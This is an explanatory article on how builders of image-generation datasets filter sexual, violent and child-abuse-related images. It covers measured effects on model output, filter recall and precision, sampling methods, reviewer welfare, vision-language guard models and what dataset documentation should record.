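| Weapons or substance abuse | 3.72% | 2.92% | 22% |
| Violence | 5.47% | 4.98% | 9% |

The drop for violence is small enough to be due to chance. It became clearer only when the researchers compared the filtered data with the 9.6% dataset. The model trained on that dataset produced violent images 7.11% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity or a wound looks like, while humiliation or hate depends more on the context of a scene.

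One experiment also suggests that a filter that misses half of the unsafe images loses a large part of the benefit of filtering. In a test with 4,000 prompts, removing half of the unsafe images reduced unsafe output from 20.0% to 18.4%, and removing all of them reduced it to 15.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether removing the second half matters more than removing the first.

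The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million images instead of 7.94 million, unsafe output across all prompts rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Anyone who picks a small subset from a large dataset should therefore check what share of it is unsafe, even if it contains fewer unsafe images than the full dataset.

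### Why unsafe output remains

Some unsafe training images may have slipped past LlavaGuard. To test this, *No Safe Dose* kept only images that four classifiers all labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the dataset, but the share of unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Training on filtered photos and other images from the web, instead of AI-generated ones, resulted in a share of 23.1%.

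The researchers concluded that a model can assemble unsafe pictures from harmless parts. The exact share of unsafe pictures is uncertain because it depends on which classifier judges the output. For the model trained on LlavaGuard's filtered data, the four classifiers gave rates between 9.2% and 19.3%. Switching to a text encoder designed to suppress unsafe concepts also helped, lowering LlavaGuard's figure from 16.6% to 9.6%.

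Later training can undo much of the benefit. Developers usually finish a generator by training it on a small set of attractive images. When the researchers did this with about 3,000 images, all safe, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the unfiltered one. The gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. Unsafe output may have risen because the extra training made the pictures more realistic, so LlavaGuard recognized more of them as unsafe.

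The same paper tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe output rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most, while nudity stayed flat. This would make sense if developers filtered their training data for nudity but paid less attention to other categories. Other explanations, such as different safety training, are hard to rule out without access to that data.

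### Can a model combine things it learned separately?

A model that has seen children and adult sexual content in separate images may be able to combine them, even if its training data contains no child sexual abuse material. Child-safety organizations therefore recommend removing pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Mostaque gave a similar reason for the filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

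Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this approach using pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. They trained generators from scratch on two datasets, before and after filtering out pictures of children. In the first dataset, the filter caught 94% of these pictures in a sample and left an estimated 9,800 overall. In the second, it caught 87% in a sample and left an estimated 519,000 overall.

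The filtered models were less likely to produce a child wearing glasses, but people could still get one with a few more attempts. Raters judged the children in these images to be about seven or eight years older than those from the unfiltered models. So filtering changed what the models learned about children but didn't remove the concept. Further training restored most of their ability to produce such images, so filtering offers little protection once a developer releases a model's weights.

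Better classifiers would not completely solve this problem. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers also tested an existing model on a fictional character that first appeared after the model's training. They could not get the model to draw the character from a description. After further training on pictures of the character, the model could draw it, including with glasses.

Removing a broader concept may work better for models whose weights stay private. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers removed all pictures of people from the training data and then could not get the model to generate any. But few users would want an image generator that can't generate people.

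Glasses are a limited substitute. The images of glasses had to show faces, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones. The researchers also expect the filter to be less effective on larger datasets, because more missed images would remain after filtering.

### Side effects that quality scores can miss

Filtering did not reduce overall image quality in *No Safe Dose*. One measure, FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better), was 28.1 with the filter and 27.9 without. But that filter removed only 1.2% of the images, compared with about 5% for DALL·E 2, and the study did not test hands, body proportions or the share of women.

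An overall score can also hide changes in particular kinds of images. The filter that Creţu and colleagues used removed about 27% of the images in each dataset, partly because it wrongly flagged many pictures of adults. Even so, their general quality score changed significantly in only two comparisons. When they generated 50 images for each of a few related words, they found more specific effects:

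- In one dataset, the filtered model produced fewer recognizable playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds had included children.
- In both datasets, women generated for "mother" looked older.
- In one dataset, images for "woman" and "mother" looked more like paintings or other artwork.

A filter with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems but caused new ones in the other dataset. An NSFW filter could cause similar problems with beaches, childbirth or life drawing, though this experiment did not test one.

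None of these experiments measured whether filtering makes a model worse at recognizing surgery, nude paintings or war photographs. It plausibly does, since removing most pictures of surgery leaves fewer examples to learn from. A fair test would train one recognition model on the full dataset, one on the filtered dataset, and a third on the full dataset minus the same number of randomly chosen images. Comparing their errors on each kind of picture would separate the effect of the filter from that of a smaller dataset.

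### Should dataset builders remove explicit images or tag them?

The main argument for keeping explicit images is that they are needed to train classifiers. When OpenAI trained a classifier to detect racy images from DALL·E 3, it first labeled the training images by whether their prompts seemed unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced safe images. It then corrected the labels using scores from a Microsoft image service. OpenAI considered the service's yes-or-no answer unreliable, so it checked 1,024 images by hand to choose its own threshold for the scores.

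The classifier also missed images in which only a small area was explicit. OpenAI selected 100,000 racy and 100,000 harmless images and pasted racy images into parts of the harmless ones. After training with these examples, the classifier caught 41 of the 64 images in a difficult test set, up from 31. A developer without explicit images could not have trained it this way.

Tags also let users change the cut-off later. Stability AI could move from a cut-off of 0.1 to 0.98 because LAION had published a score for every image. If LAION had removed everything above 0.1, Stability AI would have had to collect the missing images again.

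The main argument for removing images instead of tagging them is that many people who use the data will ignore the tags or choose a loose threshold, and their models may then learn things that are hard to remove. Tagging also leaves any illegal images in the dataset, as happened with LAION-5B. LAION points out that its datasets contain only links, but anyone who trains a model on them has to download the images. LAION has also written that an organization with limited resources cannot clean up the public web alone.

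Tags can also be misused, because people can use the scores to find explicit images as well as to avoid them. Creţu and colleagues kept their labels for pictures of children in one dataset private for a similar reason. Tagging also doesn't help people whose intimate photos are in the dataset without their consent.

Much of the disagreement comes from expecting one dataset to serve two purposes. An image generator for the general public does not need pornography in its training data, but a pornography detector does. A builder could remove explicit images from the public dataset and keep a smaller collection, with checks on consent and age, for approved researchers. *No Safe Dose* restricted access to its models and generated images in this way. This approach can't cover child sexual abuse material, which most researchers cannot legally hold. It is also harder to apply to a model that both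 recognizes and generates images, because examples that help it recognize explicit content may also teach it to produce it.

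## How can a dataset builder check a filter and make up for its errors?

A dataset builder can check a filter by running another classifier on the same images or by having people look at a sample. A second classifier is cheaper and spares people from looking at explicit images.

### DataComp's comparison with Google

Before releasing CommonPool, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023, *DataComp*) compared Google's SafeSearch with an open classifier, a version of LAION's that they had retrained on the same 682,000 or so images LAION used. To choose the open classifier's threshold, they ran both on 40,000 random images from their web crawl. They counted an image as explicit if SafeSearch graded it LIKELY or VERY_LIKELY for adult content.

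The last column of the table is not in the paper. It gives the lowest false positive rate that the flagged shares allow.

| Threshold | Open classifier flags | Google flags | False positive rate in the paper | "True positives" after manual review | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2 | 11.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2 | 5.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 3 | 3.8% |

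The paper's false positive rates don't fit its other figures. At a threshold of 0.1, the open classifier flagged 5,760 images and Google flagged 1,400. Even if the open classifier caught all 1,400, it must also have flagged 4,360 of the 38,600 images that Google passed. That is a false positive rate of at least 11.3% relative to Google, three times the printed figure. The paper does not explain how the researchers calculated these rates.

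The manual review is also hard to interpret because the meaning of "true positives" is unclear. They may be explicit images that Google flagged and the open classifier missed. Their number rises with the threshold, which could not happen if they were images the open classifier had caught, because a higher threshold flags fewer images. The text also presents the small number at 0.1 as a point in favor of that threshold. If this reading is right, reviewers confirmed only two misses at 0.1, not counting any explicit images that Google also missed.

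Gadre and colleagues chose the stricter setting of 0.1, which flagged 2,880 more images in the sample than 0.3 and, on the same reading, avoided one miss. At that rate, it flagged about 1.2 billion more of the 16.8 billion images they had downloaded. They also looked at images that Google rated likely or very likely to be racy. These were harmless, suggestive but not explicit, or already in the adult group, which supports their decision to use only the adult category.

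Agreement between two classifiers is weak evidence that they are accurate, because most images contain nothing that either would flag. If two classifiers flagged images at random, one flagging 14.4% of a dataset and the other 3.5%, they would still agree on 83% of the images.

Two classifiers can also miss the same images. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 explicit images, and 100 of them are scanned drawings that neither classifier recognizes. If both catch the other 900, the open classifier's recall relative to Google is 100%, but its true recall is 90%. The comparison can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If Google wrongly flags a statue and the open classifier passes it, the comparison counts that as a miss by the open classifier.

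Disagreements between classifiers are more useful for choosing which images people should check. Checking a few hundred of the at least 4,360 images that only the open classifier flagged would have shown roughly how many were harmless.

Gadre and colleagues did use people to test a different tool, the face detector they used to blur faces. On 3,293 random images, it had a recall of 90.5% and a precision of 75.9%, compared with 93.8% and 86.1% for Amazon's face detector. Judging by these figures, about 530 of the images had visible faces, which is plenty for measuring recall. If 1% of images were explicit, a sample of the same size would contain only about 33 explicit ones.

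### What 1,000 clean images can prove

*mOSCAR*'s builders flagged an image only if two open classifiers agreed. The first had to give it a combined score above 0.8 for "porn" and "hentai", and the second, NudeNet, had to find an exposed body part with a confidence above 0.5. They required both because they found the first classifier gender-biased, while NudeNet often flagged pictures without people.

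Their hand check found that 63.4% of 1,000 removed images were explicit, while none of 1,000 kept images were. The rate of explicit images among all kept images could still be as high as about 0.3%. This estimate uses a shortcut called the rule of three, by which the true rate is probably below 3/*n* if *n* random checks find no explicit images. At a higher rate, a sample with no explicit images would occur less than about 5% of the time.

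The step removed 0.5% of all images, or 500 out of every 100,000, and about 317 of those 500 were explicit. Of the 99,500 images kept, up to 0.3%, or about 299, could also have been explicit. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 100%.

The 0.5% includes every image in the documents that the builders discarded, not just the flagged ones, so the 51% is a lower limit for the whole procedure. The two classifiers alone may have caught less, because some explicit images may have been removed only because they shared a document with a flagged one. The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 removed images were a random sample of everything the builders discarded. If the builders checked only flagged images, the lower limit could be below 51%.

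A separate 0.5% figure in the paper refers to documents that a filter for adult words had already removed, so it doesn't apply to this calculation.

To show that recall was at least 90%, the builders would have had to check about 8,500 kept images without finding an explicit one. For 95%, they would have needed about 18,000.

### How recall fell from 97% to 30%

Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) tried to learn more from a small number of checks in *DiffusionDB*, a dataset of 14 million images that people generated with Stable Diffusion on a public chat server. They scored the images with an EfficientNet classifier from LAION and flagged those with scores above 0.5. They then labeled 5,000 images by hand.

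Wang and colleagues selected equal numbers of flagged and unflagged images, because a random sample would have contained few flagged ones. This does not distort precision, which is calculated only from flagged images. Precision was 31.5%, so about two of every three flags were wrong.

Recall in the sample was 97.2%, which works out to about 788 explicit images caught and 22 or 23 missed. That figure overstates recall in the full dataset, because unflagged images were far more common there and each miss in the sample stood for many more. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the misses by a factor. They don't state the factor, but their results imply that it was about 80.

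| | In the labeled sample | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images caught | about 788 | about 788 |
| Explicit images missed | about 22 | about 1,800 |
| Recall | 97.2% | 30.4% |

Only the adjusted figure describes the dataset, but it is uncertain because it depends on so few misses. By chance, a sample like this could have contained 14 misses, which would put recall at about 41%, or 34, which would put it at about 22%.

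LAION measured a recall of 96% when it tested its EfficientNet classifier, which is apparently the same model. A builder who relied on that figure would have expected to miss 4% of the explicit images, but the classifier missed 70%. Several differences could explain the gap. The images in DiffusionDB are AI-generated, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker had already blurred the ones it recognized as explicit, so the explicit images that remained may have been harder to detect. The annotators may also have defined NSFW more broadly than LAION did.

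### Sampling by score and by group

A builder can improve on equal halves with stratified sampling, which means dividing the dataset into bands by score, checking a random sample from each band, and weighting each band's results by its size. The table shows an invented dataset of 100 million images and a filter with a threshold of 0.5.

| Score | Images | Checks | Explicit images in the sample | Estimated explicit images in the band |
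|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 95 million | 5,000 | 1 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.5 million | 2,000 | 40 | 70,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 million | 1,000 | 400 | 400,000 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 500,000 | 500 | 450 | 450,000 |

The filter flags 1.5 million images, of which 850,000 are explicit, so its precision is 57%. The dataset has an estimated 939,000 explicit images in all, so the filter's recall is 91%.

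The two bands next to the threshold contain 4.5% of the images but get 35% of the checks. These checks help the builder decide whether to move the threshold. Lowering it to 0.1 would catch about 70,000 more explicit images but also remove 3.4 million harmless ones.

The lowest band still needs the most checks, because even a tiny error rate adds up over 95 million images. One explicit image in 5,000 checks is compatible with as many as 106,000 in the whole band, in which case recall would be 83%. A standard rule sets the number of checks in each band in proportion to

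*N* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *N* is the number of images in the band and *p* is the share the builder expects to be explicit. Here, the rule would assign a little over half of the checks to the lowest band. Users of Google's SafeSearch don't get scores, but they can use the five likelihood labels as bands.

The same method can show whether a filter makes more errors on one group than another. Suppose a dataset has 10 million photos of women and 10 million of men, and the filter flags 300,000 of the photos of women and 100,000 of those of men. Reviewers check 500 flagged photos from each group and find that 60% of the photos of women and 40% of those of men are harmless. The filter has then wrongly flagged about 180,000 photos of women, or roughly 1.8% of the total for women, and about 40,000 photos of men, or roughly 0.4% of the total for men. To compare how many sexual or violent images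 the filter missed in each group, reviewers would also need to check samples of the unflagged photos.

At least two people should label each image using a written definition, without seeing the classifier's score. Reviewers who know that the classifier gave a photo 0.95 may look harder for a reason to call it explicit.

### Correcting the flagged share

The share of images that a filter flags is not the share that is explicit, because it includes wrong flags and leaves out misses. If the builder knows the filter's error rates, a formula corrects for both. With *q* as the flagged share, *r* as recall and *f* as the false positive rate, the base rate *b* is

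*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. LAION's classifier flagged 3% of LAION-5B, or 175 million images. If its recall were 95% and its false positive rate 2%, the correction would lower the estimate of explicit images to about 1.1%, or 63 million.

The share of remaining images that are explicit after filtering is *b* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*), or about one in 1,800 in this example.

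The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. It doubles to 2.1% if the rate is 1% instead of 2%, and it becomes negative if the rate is above 3%, which means the assumed error rates can't be right for this dataset. A builder should therefore measure the error rates on a sample of the same dataset. To compare how often women and men appear in explicit images, the builder should correct each group's flagged share with that group's own error rates.

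The formula corrects only the total. It can't identify which images the filter got wrong.

### Flagging an image if any classifier does

Aubin and colleagues removed an image from MONET if any of their three classifiers flagged it, accepting more false positives in order to miss as little as possible. *mOSCAR* instead removed an image only if two classifiers flagged it.

Suppose three classifiers each catch 90% of explicit images and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. Removing every image that at least one of them flags would catch 99.9% of the explicit images and lose 3% of the harmless ones. Removing only the images that all three flag would catch 73% and lose almost no harmless images. In practice, classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so combining them helps less, and it won't catch a kind of image that none of them recognizes.

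This rule also removes some kinds of harmless images more than others. Aubin and colleagues looked at examples from different score ranges and found that images just above Bumble's threshold were mostly mildly unsafe or even safe, typically sculptures and paintings with nudity. Many images that Falcon rejected were not clearly unsafe either. Aubin and colleagues did not count these errors, so we don't know how much art the rule wrongly removes from the dataset. If only one classifier wrongly flags a group too often, that group will still lose images under this rule.

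To look for harmful images the filter had missed, Aubin and colleagues inspected the 100 images in the filtered dataset whose embeddings were most similar to those of a small set of NSFW images. They found nothing harmful. This is a good way to find misses because it searches where they are most likely. But it covers only the kinds of images in the starting set, and it can't provide a miss rate because the 100 images were not a random sample.

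### Checking the text and the source

A caption can reveal an explicit image that the image classifier misses. Gadre and colleagues ran every caption through Detoxify, an open model that scores text for categories such as threats, obscenity and sexual content, and removed a pair if any score exceeded 0.1. Detoxify still missed some explicit captions and performed poorly on other languages, acronyms and innuendo. A stricter threshold was impractical because, on a sample of a million captions, lowering it to 0.01 would have raised the share flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33.4%. Their text and image filters together removed about 19% of all pairs.

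Word lists are simpler but cruder. *mOSCAR* covers 163 languages, but its list of adult words is in English, so most of the documents removed using that list were English. The builders acknowledge that this filter probably discarded harmless pages by communities that use explicit words in a non-sexual way. A second filter used lists of toxic words in each language and removed a document if it contained two of them. The builders read 1,000 of the removed documents in each of English and French and found toxic content in 568, or 28% if that is the total for both languages.

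Text filters don't help if an explicit image has a harmless caption, and neither do filters that check whether the text fits the image. *mOSCAR* used that kind of filter to drop irrelevant pictures such as advertisements, about 10% of the images in each document, not to find explicit ones. A safety check has to judge the image and text together, as Bao and colleagues do for text inside a picture, such as a meme. Their system extracts the words and gives them to a language model along with descriptions of the picture, since the combination can be offensive even if neither part is.

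Site blocklists take even less work, because they require only the web address. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million images whose addresses contained the name of a stock-photo company, 1.45 million of them from Dreamstime. A list of pornographic sites would work the same way but miss copies on social media or image hosts. Even after Aubin and colleagues applied their blocklist, watermark detectors flagged another 3.36 million images, some of which were probably stock photos on other sites. A blocklist also removes the harmless images on a listed site. In the CommonPool audit, most pairs from NSFW sites had no explicit caption, though nobody checked the images.

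### Human review

People can correct a filter's mistakes, but reviewing everything it flags is slow. At five seconds per image, one person would need about a year of full-time work for the 1.5 million flagged images in the invented dataset above. The 8,500 checks in the stratified sample would take about 12 hours, and the reviewer would see about 900 explicit images instead of 850,000.

Reviewing these images can harm reviewers. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) cites a lawsuit by two Microsoft moderators who said they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers designed an experiment to find out how much of an image people need to see to classify it. They collected 785 images (300 sexual, 239 graphic and 246 safe) and planned to have online workers classify them unblurred, at two levels of blur, and with tools for uncovering parts of a blurred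 image or reducing the blur. They planned to measure both the workers' accuracy and their emotional state.

The paper describes only the plan, so it does not show whether blurring protects reviewers or how many errors it causes. Blurring seems more promising for nudity, which often remains recognizable from shapes and colors, than for a small wound or a weapon in the background. Dang and colleagues also point out that moderators may have to report certain material, such as child sexual abuse images. A dataset builder should run hash matching and agree on a reporting procedure before anyone looks at the images.

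### Vision-language models with a written policy

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A dataset builder can give it a written policy, such as "remove sexual nudity but keep medical and artistic nudity", and change the policy without retraining the model.

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on human-labeled images. Its policy has nine categories, each with a list of what is allowed and what is not. For each image, the model returns a rating, a category and a reason. They used it to audit the 1.3 million images in ImageNet. It assigned about 36,000 images to the category for weapons and substance abuse but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. In all, it rated about 20,000 images unsafe, half as many as Q16 had flagged in the same dataset.

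In a 2025 revision of the paper, the larger LlavaGuard model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88% on the researchers' own test set. GPT-4o had a recall of 56% and a precision of 81%, and OpenAI's moderation model had 45% and 48%, respectively. The test favored LlavaGuard because it was trained on labels the same team made under the same policy. People who reviewed its ratings on other datasets agreed with 88% of them, but they could see the model's answers, which may have influenced them.

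*SafeVision* (2025) compared a similar model with older filters. The table shows the share of images each classified correctly in two of the paper's tests.

| Model | NSFW images | Violent images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 85.2% | 15.1% | 0.096 |
| NudeNet | 43.8% | 0% | 0.034 |
| Q16 | 6.5% | 63.9% | 0.562 |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 88.3% | 61.1% | 0.211 |
| GPT-4o, with explanations | 93.2% | 87.2% | 5.011 |
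| SafeVision, labels only | 96.9% | 87.7% | 0.065 |

The gap on violence is large partly because the older filters NudeNet and LAION's detector look only for sexual content. The scores also seem to measure only recall. A weapon detector scored exactly 0% on the NSFW images. If that set had included harmless images, the detector would have got some of them right by not flagging them. The table therefore does not show how many harmless images each model would remove.

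SafeVision's largest test set has the same weakness as DataComp's comparison with Google. Its images came from LAION-400M, and the researchers kept a harmful image only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category. This excludes harmful images the models disagreed on, and if all four made the same mistake, the test counts that mistake as the correct answer. On a second set, which the researchers labeled by hand, SafeVision classified 91% of the images correctly and GPT-4o 76%.

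In newer results, violent images are still harder to classify than sexual ones. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), the best model had an F1 score of 0.89 on the sexual images in UnsafeBench and 0.71 on the violent ones. Stable Diffusion's safety checker had scored 0.79 on the sexual images.

Models don't always follow the policy they receive. The same paper tested them under five policies, using 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an editing program had changed only the unsafe detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. The most permissive policy allowed every image, but the larger LlavaGuard model still flagged about half. One model that the researchers had trained only on this policy passed every image under the four stricter ones.

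Song and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on images whose correct label depended on the policy. People were right 89% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 74%, GPT-5.4 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57%. Their own model reached 86% on policies like those in its training but 70% on new ones. Many models did better on nudity and violence than on categories such as privacy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

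Bao and colleagues also describe how vision-language models overlook small details, misread implied meanings and sometimes refuse to judge an explicit image. Their system enlarges suspicious regions and prompts for several descriptions, which takes more computing time. A builder also has to decide how to treat refusals. Counting them as flags would remove some harmless images, while ignoring them would keep some of the most explicit ones.

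Speed is becoming less of an obstacle, since the small LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor. A builder can save more time by running a faster classifier on every image at a low threshold and using the slower model only on the images it flags. The slower model can then restore harmless images that were wrongly flagged, including photos of surgery or breastfeeding that the policy allows. It can't catch explicit images that the faster classifier passed, so the builder still needs to check a sample of the images that passed.

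### What the documentation should record

Later users can judge a filter only if they know exactly what the builder ran. The documentation should include:

- the name and version of each classifier, the date it ran, and the full policy and instructions for a vision-language model
- the categories and thresholds, and whether one flag was enough or several classifiers had to agree
- the size of the images at the time, since Gadre and colleagues, for example, shrank theirs to at most 512 pixels per side
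- the number of images that each filter flagged and removed, with images in discarded documents counted separately
- which parts of the dataset each filter covered
- the hand checks, including how the builder chose the sample, the definition the reviewers used, how often they agreed, and the estimated recall and precision with margins of error
- error rates for women and men, for photographs and art, and for other groups that matter for the dataset's purpose.

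The date a classifier was run matters most for commercial services, whose models can change between runs. Builders should also publish the scores of the images they keep. Gadre and colleagues dropped the NSFW scores from the data they released, so a user who wants a stricter threshold has to run a classifier again.

The datasheet for MONET, a set of standard questions and answers about the dataset, is a useful but incomplete example. Aubin and colleagues report how many images came from each source, describe the filters in order and provide a contact for removal requests. They list the removal of child sexual abuse material among their safety steps, but they relied on LAION's cleaned release for this, so the step covered only the LAION images, which make up fewer than half of the final dataset. They keep old versions available so that other researchers can reproduce results. However, they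 correct only the latest version, so an image removed on request stays in the earlier ones.
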